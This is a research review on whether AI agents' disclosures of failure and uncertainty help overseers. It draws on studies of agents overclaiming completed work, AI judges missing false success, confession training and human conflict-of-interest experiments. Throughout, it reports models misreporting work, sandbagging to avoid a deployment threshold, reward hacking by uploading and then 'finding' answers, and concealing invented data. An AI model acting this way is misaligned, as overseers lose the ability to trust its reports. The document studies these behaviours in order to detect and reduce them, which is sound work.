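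Jeffries calls the code that turns a tool's result into text a formatter, and describes it as warped when the tool works but the text misrepresents what it did. Besides the hidden cap on results, he found three other defects:

- A tool searched only the first million characters of a long document, but its output stated that it had searched the full text.
- A draft version of a tool estimated page numbers and presented them as exact.
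- Tools returned identification numbers without showing whether they referred to documents or to page scans, which had separate numbering.

In the experiment, Jeffries presented the same tool results in two versions, one with the warped wording and one with a clear wording that stated the limits. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions from each version. The table shows the share of answers containing a claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.

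| What the warped wording hid | Warped wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the document was not searched | 100% | 8% |
| The list of results was cut short | 62% | 0% |
| The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| The number identified a document, not a scan | 100% | 94% |

The clear wording hardly helped with the identification numbers. Agents kept presenting document numbers as scan numbers even when a label gave the type, and Jeffries concludes that the software must enforce the distinction.

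AI verifiers that read the same output made the same mistakes. Jeffries wrote one false answer for each case and asked three verifiers whether the tool output supported it. For the first three defects, the verifiers accepted the false answers 90 times out of 90 with the warped wording and rejected them 90 times out of 90 with the clear wording. A further test used 46 false answers written by agents. When the verifiers saw only the warped output, they accepted 98% of these answers, whether they were asked if the output supported the answers or if the answers were correct. When they also received the missing facts, they accepted 61% as supported but none as correct. The verifiers could recognise these errors, but they needed both the missing facts and a question about whether the answers were correct.

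The study does not show how common such defects are, because Jeffries chose cases where he already knew of one. Each agent saw a single tool result and could not investigate further. The clear wording also included some instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the improvement was not due to disclosure alone. An audit prompt that Jeffries wrote also found warped formatters in OpenClaw and Hermes, two widely used open-source agent systems.

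Because their tools had hidden a limit from them, these agents could accurately describe everything they had seen and still mislead the user. Checking the report against the log would have revealed no errors, and a more honest agent still could not have reported the limit.

### AI judges as readers of reports

Software teams increasingly use a language model to judge whether an agent has succeeded, so the judge reads the agent's disclosures in the overseer's place. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested how well judges detect false success, in which an agent tells a customer that a refund or booking has gone through but the database shows that it has not. Five judge models read simulated customer-service conversations under several sets of instructions. None reached an AUROC above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. A simple classifier trained on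 word patterns reached about 0.83, so the conversations contained usable clues.

Advani also compared false successes with honest failures, in which the agent said that it could not complete the task. Although the agent had failed in both, the judges rated the honest failures as much more likely to be failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, conversations with confident completion language scored 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed". In a preliminary test, rewriting the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style changed the judges' verdicts in roughly 20–25% of cases. An agent selected or trained on such verdicts would do better by hiding its failures.

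Confident language is only part of the explanation. In a second set of tasks, the judges saw only the agents' actions, with no closing message, and did no better. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) ran a randomised test in which three judges assessed 2,100 code changes, each shown alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message from another task. Adding the agent's own message shifted the acceptance rate for failed changes by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero.

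The two studies' results may differ because closing messages matter most when the judge has little other evidence. Li's judges could read the code, while Advani's had to infer the state of a database from a conversation. But Li's judges were also newer models, and neither study tested whether the available evidence explains the difference. Li's judges were unreliable even with the code. In his main experiment, where they saw no closing message, they accepted a median of 40% to 66% of each agent's failed changes.

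Giving a judge better evidence helps more than hiding the report from it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a language-model judge caught 32 percentage points more errors when it could see the material the output was generated from, and what the judge saw mattered more than which model was judging. But a judge can have the evidence and still miss unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small Claude model check agents' claims against their logs, and it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader had found unsupported, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. FaithDetector did much better with a stronger model and a detailed guide to what to compare.

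Even a judge that inspects the work directly can be swayed by someone else's opinion of it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt falsely stated that an expert had found the task unsuccessful. The judge checked the folder and confirmed that the agent had moved all 21 files as requested, but still scored the run at 45%.

### What silence tells an overseer

An overseer who reads a report that mentions no gap is likely to take this as a sign that there is none. The OverclaimBench results show how weak that sign can be. Agents skipped files in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs but admitted a gap in only 152. Of the other 988 runs, 622 were incomplete, so the lack of an admission lowers the chance of a skipped file only from 67.9% to 63%.

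A report that mentions no gaps is stronger evidence of complete work when the model admits its gaps more often. Claude Opus 5 admitted gaps in 41% of its incomplete runs, so the absence of an admission lowers the chance of a skipped file from 61% to 48%. GPT-5.6 luna admitted them in 4%, so the chance falls only from 78% to 77%. An overseer who does not know how often a model admits gaps cannot tell how much to infer from a report that mentions none.

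Agents' admissions of incomplete work appear to be more dependable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with records of their work and found that the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure. An overseer therefore has good reason to believe an agent that says its work is unfinished.

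An overseer has less reason to believe that the gap an agent admits is the only one, or the one that matters. In one OverclaimBench release check, Claude Opus 5 disclosed that it had read about 100 files in full and had only run targeted searches on the remaining 120 or so. It missed two planted defects, both in files it had read in full. An overseer who relied on this disclosure and checked only the files the model had searched would have found neither defect.

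## Training models to admit uncertainty and failure

Agents may guess, or present unfinished work as complete, because their training rewarded these behaviors. Developers can change how they score a model's answers, or keep that scoring and reward a separate report in which the model admits its failures.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They trace such errors partly to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit that it does not know, but most tests do not reward this.

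These tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If one answers "I don't know" to those 40 and the other guesses, the first scores 60 and the second scores 70 on average, despite giving about 30 wrong answers.

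Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but such a reply may still score below a fair answer that contains false statements. One of the nine, SWE-bench, scores a code change by whether it passes a set of tests, so an agent that submits a broken change scores the same as one that reports it could not find a fix.

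Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. The test designer picks a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering is better than abstaining when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,$$

which simplifies to $p>t$. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. With a 1-point penalty, the model that guessed in the example drops from 70 points to 40, while the model that admitted ignorance keeps its 60.

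Ideally the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does, but that harm varies with the task and the user. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to include its confidence threshold, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. A model can then adjust its caution to the threshold instead of having to infer the penalty. The researchers also want the change made in mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because a few specialised honesty tests cannot outweigh many tests that reward guessing.

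A penalty gives a model a reason to abstain when $p$ is low, but the model still has to estimate $p$. The models in Kaddour and colleagues' study were so overconfident that a 50% threshold would probably have prevented few of their failures.

### Rewarding accurate confidence and faithful hedges

"I don't know" also withholds an answer that might have been useful. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained models to give both an answer and a numerical confidence $q$. Their reward combines a point for correctness with the Brier score:

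$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a correct answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 10% confidence, the reward for a wrong answer is only −0.01. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the true chance $p$ of being right. That maximum is $p^2$, so the model can still increase its reward by finding a better answer. Damani and colleagues report that this training improved both accuracy and calibration, whereas rewarding correctness alone often makes calibration worse.

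For hedges, researchers measure whether the wording matches the model's internal confidence, a property called faithful calibration. For a response of $L$ sentences, Liu and Cohan define it as

$$F=1-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(s_l)-\mathrm{conf}(s_l)\bigr|$$

where $\mathrm{dec}(s_l)$ is how decisive sentence $l$ sounds to a reader and $\mathrm{conf}(s_l)$ is the model's internal confidence in it, both from 0 to 1. A flat assertion that the model holds with 40% confidence loses 0.6. The usual summary score, cMFG, averages $F$ over the different levels of internal confidence, so a model that never hedges gets only about 0.5.

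*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports cMFG scores of 0.82 and 0.83 after training two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The original Llama model and a version trained with an earlier method both failed to match their wording to their confidence when it was low, which is when an overseer most needs a hedge. The new method relies on a rewriting step that draws on sample hedges for each confidence level. The score rose from 0.77 with five samples per level to 0.82 with twenty.

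Developers can also correct the hedges after the model has answered, without retraining it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses this approach, which outperformed instructions in the prompt. The results can be no better than the initial confidence estimate, and the most robust estimate comes from repeated sampling. Even wording that perfectly matches the model's confidence misleads if that confidence is misplaced.

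### A separate reward for admitting failure

Hedges express doubt about an answer, but an agent may also have broken an instruction and left that out of its report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for exposing such cases, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers a request as usual. A reward model, an AI system that grades outputs during training, scores the answer on qualities such as correctness, style and safety.
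2. A system message then asks for a confession. The model lists every explicit or implicit instruction that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.
3. A separate reward model scores only the confession. It checks whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered.
4. Training applies this second score to the confession alone, so an admission costs the main answer nothing.

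ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that researchers used confession training 25% of the time and ordinary task training the rest of the time.

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of these counts were wrong. In its confession, it marked the topic instruction as followed and the sentence-length instruction as broken.

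Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model that can fool the grader of its answers might also be able to fool the grader of its confessions, but will usually have less reason to. They imagine a programming task so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training therefore encourages cheating. The model then has to write a confession. A false denial might fool the second grader half the time, but an honest admission can show exactly how the cheat works. If the grader accepts 90% of such admissions, admitting the cheat earns an average reward of 0.9, while denying it earns 0.5. Admitting the cheat earns more even if the grader is quite easy to fool, as long as it accepts true admissions more often than false denials.

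Barak and colleagues expect this condition to hold best for blatant, deliberate cheating, because the model can easily supply evidence of it. The condition could fail for subtler misconduct. For example, a model might tamper with a measurement in a way the grader almost never notices, so that a denial passes 98% of the time. If an honest explanation is complicated enough to confuse the grader and passes only 90% of the time, training would favour the denial.

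OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set word counts for each sentence, as in the chef's letter, and the grader was bad at counting. During training, the answers increasingly satisfied the weak grader while their true accuracy fell. Confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly 100% of its failures. This supports the argument for faults that are easy to confirm once pointed out. OpenAI did not repeat the experiment without the confession reward, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from that reward.

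### How often the model confessed

In its announcement, OpenAI reported a "false negative" rate of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This means that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. The rate is low partly because the model often behaved well. A model that misbehaved in 4.4% of responses and never confessed would have the same rate. Quartz instead reported that the model fails to confess about 4.4% of the time when it breaks the rules.

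The model's actual record after breaking the rules was weaker. It confessed 74.3% of the time on average, according to Particle News' *OpenAI tests confession channel to get AI models to admit misbehavior*, so about one violation in four went unconfessed. Results varied between tests. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of the 12 evaluations. The article also gives a breakdown for the five evaluations that tested for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements:

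| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The shares add up to 95.3%, so rates calculated from them are approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. About 6% of responses without a confession contained a hallucination, compared with 44% of all responses in the table. A missing confession was therefore evidence that an answer was sound, whereas in OverclaimBench an agent's failure to mention a gap was almost no evidence that it had read every file. The tests are too different for a close comparison, but one likely reason for the difference is that a confession answers a direct request to list failures. About 22% of the confessions were false alarms, so an overseer who rejected every answer with a confession would discard some good ones.

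### What confession training changed

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Their tests differed from the training tasks, and each targeted a particular kind of bad behaviour. A separate AI judge classified how each confession dealt with that behaviour.

Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even before training it usually denied misbehaving, correctly, or did not mention the behaviour. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that the behaviour had caused it to fail an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. A definite admission is more useful to an overseer than a hedge. The change could reflect more careful self-checking as well as greater honesty.

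The results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly. After training, fewer of its confessions counted as full admissions, but the researchers read them and found that most of the apparent misses were borderline cases. In these, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it had done so to keep its score from exceeding the threshold. An overseer would know from such a confession to reject the answers, but could mistake deliberate underperformance for lack of ability.

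OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions in its original tests to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realised it had made a mistake. This eases the worry about deception, but it means that confessions are least reliable when an overseer also has no other warning, such as when a tool hides its limits from the agent. Barak and colleagues note that the fixed format may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

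Training a model to admit factual errors can also lead it to admit kinds of misconduct that the training didn't cover. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned a model on 770 examples in which it was asked about its earlier answers and admitted any factual errors. The researchers then gave the model hidden objectives to pursue while working as an agent, and questioned it afterwards. It admitted the objectives almost every time, even when it was instructed to keep them secret or given a decoy to offer instead. Without the fine-tuning, questioning revealed almost nothing. But the objectives came from written instructions, so the result may not apply to objectives that a model acquires during training.

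### Keeping the reward for bad behaviour

Confession training rewards a model for admitting that it cheated and lets it keep the reward it got by cheating, so the training gives it no reason to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it", and presents them as a tool for monitoring models and diagnosing problems.

Punishing a model for admitting that it cheated would discourage it from admitting it. Suppose a successful answer and an accepted confession are worth one point each, and the model has already fooled the grader that scores its answer. If it admits the cheat and keeps the point for the answer, it gets 2 points. If it denies the cheat and has a 50% chance of being believed, it gets 1.5 on average. But if developers took back the point for the answer after an admission, admitting the cheat would earn only 1 point, less than the average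 for denying it. ML Safety Newsletter similarly argues that training away whatever a monitoring tool reveals favours both models that behave well and models that behave badly and hide it.

There is little evidence on whether confession training changes the main answers. In the weak-grader experiment, the model's confessions became more honest while its main answers became less accurate. The flawed reward for those answers explains the decline, so it is not evidence of moral licensing, in which people feel freer to behave badly after doing something that seems good. OpenAI trained a control model without confessions but did not report in its announcement how the two models' main answers compared. The rewards for confessions and main answers are separate, but both train the same model, so side effects in either direction are possible.

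Barak and colleagues say that improving the main answers will require other methods. One candidate is to reward beneficial traits directly in realistic scenarios, as Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training scenarios.

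### Use in released models

In December 2025, OpenAI called confessions a proof of concept, tested with relatively little computing power and data. A month later, Barak and colleagues proposed adding them to all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning for production models. This is practical because grading a confession does not require knowing in advance whether the answer broke the rules. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since used confessions to train a released model.

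OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they arise. It also reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra on coding tasks chosen to tempt models into false reports, such as claiming a check they had not made. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often. OpenAI changed several parts of the training between the two models, so these gains cannot be credited to the penalties alone.

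Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers monitor this reasoning for signs of misconduct, so they may eventually need other evidence. OpenAI found that confessions still worked when a model answered without a chain of thought. But in early tests by Barak and colleagues, an AI monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases. Many of those tests involved detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which confession training does not target.

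Honesty is a core training objective for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the model's system card. Anthropic defines honesty to include expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low.

Direct penalties have not eliminated concealment. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data. *When AI Starts to "Lie"* (Li Jia, 2026), a Chinese-language article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a model that uploaded its own answer to the internet and then pretended to have found it by browsing, to earn a training reward. OpenAI responded by strengthening its penalties for such behaviour. In another case, a model could not find the historical figures it needed,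 so it invented plausible ones and concealed this until someone asked it directly. Routinely asking the model to confess might have exposed the invented figures sooner.

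## Whether advisors behave worse after disclosing

Confession training rewards a model for admitting its failures, but extra admissions are less useful if the rest of the model's work gets worse. Some research on human advisors suggests this could happen. In two experiments, advisors with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when the person they were advising knew about the conflict. Other experiments found that disclosure did no harm or improved the advice, and the most comparable studies of AI models found little sign that models behave worse after disclosing.

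### Coin jars and house prices

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) reported the first of these experiments, which used jars of coins, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain describes it in detail in a dissertation of the same title, along with the second, larger experiment, which was about house prices.

In the coin experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University acted as either estimators or advisors. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each one for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisors examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Estimators earned up to $5 per jar for accuracy, and nothing if their guess was more than $5 off.

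One group of advisors earned money on the same scale, so they earned the most by helping the estimator. The rest had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, from $1 for a guess 50 cents to a dollar too high up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. For about half of these advisors, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion, stating that the advisor's pay depended on how high the estimate was. Every advisor also recorded a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how far the advice departed from what the advisor believed.

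| Average per jar | Advisor paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
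| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisors whose conflict was disclosed suggested values $7.10 above their private estimates, compared with $3.32 when it was not disclosed. Estimators who saw the disclosure set their estimates further from the advice, $7.64 away instead of $5.17, though this difference could be due to chance. Even so, their errors were about 30% larger. They also earned less and their advisors earned more, but both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

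Participants tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, which complicates the result. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, almost exactly the average guess in the disclosed group. That group's larger errors therefore came from guesses that were too high and guesses that were too low, not from overestimating on average.

The house experiment gave people better information. Its 261 participants worked in fixed pairs through four rounds, estimating the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which ranged from $175,000 to about $200,000. Only the advisors saw tax valuations and the prices of comparable houses. Conflicted advisors earned more the further the estimate exceeded the sale price, up to $50,000 above it. Those in the disclosure group copied out by hand a statement telling the estimator about this incentive.

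| Average per house | Advisor paid for accuracy, not disclosed | Paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $202,978 | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Estimator's guess | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |
| Advisor's earnings | $1.86 | $2.67 | $2.98 |

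A fourth group, in which advisors disclosed that they earned more for accuracy, gave almost the same advice as the first. Disclosing a conflict, by contrast, raised the average suggestion by about $19,000. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by $25,609 instead of $11,216, but this extra discount of about $14,000 was smaller than the increase in the suggestions. They earned over a third less per house than estimators who did not know, a statistically significant difference. Their average guess was also about $8,000 higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

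The disclosure would probably have helped if the advisors had not reacted to it. If estimators had taken $25,609 off the $236,138 that advisors suggested when the conflict was hidden, they would have guessed about $210,500. That is closer to the houses' average sale price of about $190,400 than the $221,209 that uninformed estimators reached. Estimators might have taken off somewhat less from less inflated advice, but the harm still depended largely on the change in the advisors' behaviour. Whether AI disclosures help overseers therefore depends largely on whether an agent changes its behaviour in a similar way.

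### Why estimators discounted too little

A disclosed conflict of interest shows which way the advice is biased but not by how much. In the house experiment, some advisors exaggerated much more than others, so no single correction would have suited every estimator. The spread was wider with disclosure (a standard deviation of about $56,000, compared with $36,000 without it).

People also find it hard to set aside a number once they have seen it, an effect called anchoring. Cain describes a test in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low, along with one of four warnings. Two warned that the source wanted an answer that was too high or too low, one that the number was random, and one, much like a generic disclaimer, only that the source might have been trying to influence the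 answer. The suggestions pulled the answers strongly towards them, and none of the warnings, specific or vague, had a significant effect.

Estimators did not become detectably better at resisting inflated advice, even though the researchers announced true values during the later rounds of both experiments. Cain suggests that estimators might have learned with many more rounds, and expects disclosure to help experienced clients, such as institutional investors, who know how much to discount advice. A developer who uses the same agent every day could also learn how much to discount its outputs, if she finds out which ones were wrong.

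Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that people discount biased advice better when they can compare it with unbiased advice. As Loewenstein and colleagues describe the study, people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, with or without disclosure. They gave it less weight when an unconflicted advisor also advised them, but only if they knew which advisor had the conflict, the biased advice was clearly biased, and both pieces of advice arrived together. A second AI system could supply such a comparison cheaply, although two models with similar training may share a bias.

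### Two explanations for the extra exaggeration

Advisors exaggerate strategically to offset the discount they expect. In the coin experiment, a conflicted advisor's pay stopped rising once the estimate was just over $5 too high. An advisor who expected the estimator to accept the advice in full would suggest a value about $5 too high, while one who expected her to subtract $3 would suggest a value about $8 too high.

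Moral licensing occurs when disclosure makes an advisor feel freer to exaggerate. Some advisors hold back out of concern for the client, but once she has been warned, they may feel that she can look after herself and that exaggerating is acceptable.

Both explanations predict more inflated advice after disclosure, so the coin and house experiments cannot distinguish between them. The 2011 studies tested each one. In the study of strategic exaggeration, many of the advisors who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased. A smaller group made it less biased because they expected clients to dismiss an obvious exaggeration. In the study of moral licensing, participants judged giving biased advice to mislead someone as less unethical if a disclosure came first.

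These results suggest that disclosure can affect both an advisor's strategic calculations and moral judgement. They do not show how much each contributes to the extra exaggeration, and people who judge a deception leniently will not necessarily commit it. The difference matters for AI because a system could exaggerate strategically if it pursued a goal and predicted how its reader would respond, whereas moral licensing in the human sense requires a feeling of obligation that disclosure can weaken.

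### When disclosure did not backfire

The estimators in the coin and house experiments could not punish a dishonest advisor. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, tested what happens when clients can refuse to act on advice and, in some groups, penalise it. They paired 202 students as investors and advisors. Each investor had 100 points, worth $10, and chose how many to stake on predicting a hidden number between 1 and 100. A prediction within 10 of the number doubled the stake, and a worse one halved it.

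The advisor knew that the number lay between 26 and 50, so unbiased advice was the midpoint, 38. The true number was 32. An advisor earned 100 points plus a bonus of 40% of whatever the investor predicted, but got no bonus if the investor staked nothing. In the groups with sanctions, investors could commit in advance to punishing bad advice. An investor who had done so and lost paid 10 points, and the advisor lost 25 points if the advice had been more than 10 away from the true number.

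| Group | Advisor's bias (distance from 38) | Investor's error | Investor's earnings in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disclosed, no sanctions | 20 | 22 | 93 |
| Not disclosed, sanctions | 20 | 23 | 102 |
| Disclosed, no sanctions | 15 | 22 | 112 |
| Disclosed, sanctions | 10 | 14 | 134 |

Disclosure alone did not increase the bias, and its apparent fall from 20 to 15 could be due to chance. Church and Kuang suggest that advisors wanted to look unbiased so that investors would stake something. Without sanctions, 22% of the investors who knew about the conflict staked nothing, compared with none of those who did not know.

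Disclosure combined with sanctions halved the bias, even though only 15% of investors in that group chose to punish bad advice. At that rate, the expected fine was at most 3.75 points, less than the 4 points an advisor gained by raising a prediction by 10. The advisors did not know the rate, so they may have overestimated the risk of being fined. Investors in every group adjusted the advice far too little. Those with both disclosure and sanctions did better mainly because they received better advice.

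*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses two other favourable results. Koch and Schmidt (2010) found that disclosure reduced bias when clients received feedback and advisors could build reputations. Sah (2019) found that disclosure reduced bias in medical settings, where professional norms require advisors to put clients first and a disclosure can remind them of that duty.

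Cain and Banker object that all three sets of experiments made it unrealistically clear that advisors were lying. Koch and Schmidt gave advisors a narrow range that contained the true value, and many recommended a figure outside it. Feedback often exposed the lie, which made the disclosed conflict look much worse in the next round. In Church and Kuang's experiment, the fine applied automatically, so an investor did not have to work out whether bad advice was due to bias or bad luck.

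In some of Sah's experiments, the medical advisors knew that one option was clearly better for the client, while the financial advisors could plausibly believe in what they recommended, so the difference between them may have had little to do with medical norms. When Sah made the better option clear in both settings, disclosure reduced deliberate lying. Cain and Banker argue that this result is weak evidence about ordinary medical bias, in which a doctor sincerely comes to believe that the treatment that pays more is also better.

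Cain helped run the original experiments and so has a position to defend. The objection is also weaker against Church and Kuang's groups without sanctions. Investors there did not know the advisor's range and received advice only once, so they could not catch a lie, yet disclosure still did not increase bias. But concern for reputation may not always prevent disclosure from doing harm. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report a later coin-jar experiment in which advisors had reputations to protect, and they warn that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse. They add that it may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients.

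The distinction between plain lies and deniable bias also applies to AI agents. An agent's log can expose a false claim to have read a file, much as feedback exposed the advisors in Koch and Schmidt's experiment. An agent's stated confidence, however, is as deniable as the judgement of a doctor, whose reasoning patients can rarely inspect.

None of these experiments tests whether advisors give worse advice after admitting that they are unsure or that they left something unchecked.

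### Whether good deeds license bad ones

Psychologists use the term moral licensing for a wider range of behaviour. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024) quotes a definition from a review by Mullen and Monin, in which a good act leads to worse later behaviour than a neutral act would. Someone who gives to charity and then cheats at a game shows licensing only if a person who had done nothing notable would have cheated less.

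In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, a review that uses meta-analysis, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) note that after a moral act, people sometimes offset it with worse behaviour and sometimes keep behaving well. Martuza and Kim (2024) repeated one study of these effects and found only the second, according to *When Does Feeling Moral Actually Make You a Better Person?*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

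Differences in whether participants were observed may help explain the mixed results. Rotella, Jung and colleagues, in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found stronger licensing when others were watching. If people feel licensed partly because others have seen them behave well, disclosure could be a likely trigger, since it always has an audience.

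This research, however, is only loosely related to the coin and house experiments. The conflicted advisors in those experiments did not choose whether to disclose, so disclosing was not a good deed on their part. If they felt licensed, it was because the estimator had been warned. Evidence for or against licensing after good deeds therefore does not settle whether the disclosure results are correct.

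### How models behave in similar tests

In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) tested whether a good deed in the prompt changes a language model's next moral choice. In a typical prompt, the model played Alex, who had done something good, bad or neutral the week before. A utility company had credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and the model had to choose whether Alex would return all of it, half or none. The earlier deed had nothing to do with this choice. The researchers measured the probability the model gave each option.

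All eight models were more likely to choose the most ethical option after a good deed than after a neutral one, by between 0.3 and 9.7 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant in five. This is a consistency effect, the opposite of licensing. Bad deeds had smaller effects, most of them inconclusive.

Some of the effect may come from the prompt's general tone. In three models, a pleasant event with no moral content also made the ethical option more likely, and in three models a good deed by a different person did so.

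An agent's own disclosure also stays in its context as it works, so the same tendency could make an honest disclosure lead to more honest work. But the experiment was very different from that situation. Its models were small, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and they chose a single letter on behalf of a fictional person. No one in the story had received a warning, so the experiment had no equivalent of the licence that human advisors may take from a disclosure.

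Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested advice more directly, using a model of communication that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. An AI advisor sees a number $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a reader, who then picks a number $a$. The reader wants $a$ to equal $\omega$, while the advisor wants it to be higher by a fixed amount $b$. Their payoffs are

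$$U_{\text{reader}}=-(a-\omega)^2,\qquad U_{\text{advisor}}=-(a-\omega-b)^2$$

If the reader believes every message, the advisor gains by reporting $\omega+b$. If she expects this and subtracts $b$, the advisor gains by reporting $\omega+2b$, and she then has reason to subtract more. This exaggeration has no natural stopping point, so exact figures cannot stay credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that the advisor can still convey useful information by naming a range. When $b$ is 0.01, at most seven ranges can stay credible. When $b$ is 0.12, only two can, one below 0.26 and one above it.

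Hasani Balyani and colleagues collected 39,569 messages from eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Without hints about the theory, the models mostly reported $\omega+b$, rather than switching to ranges or exaggerating more and more. When $b$ was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

A reader who knows $b$ can subtract it to recover the true number, but otherwise the reader is misled by exactly that amount. Disclosing the size of the bias would therefore be enough to undo it, and the advisor would gain nothing by exaggerating. The estimators in the house experiment could not make this correction because they knew only that their advisors wanted high estimates.

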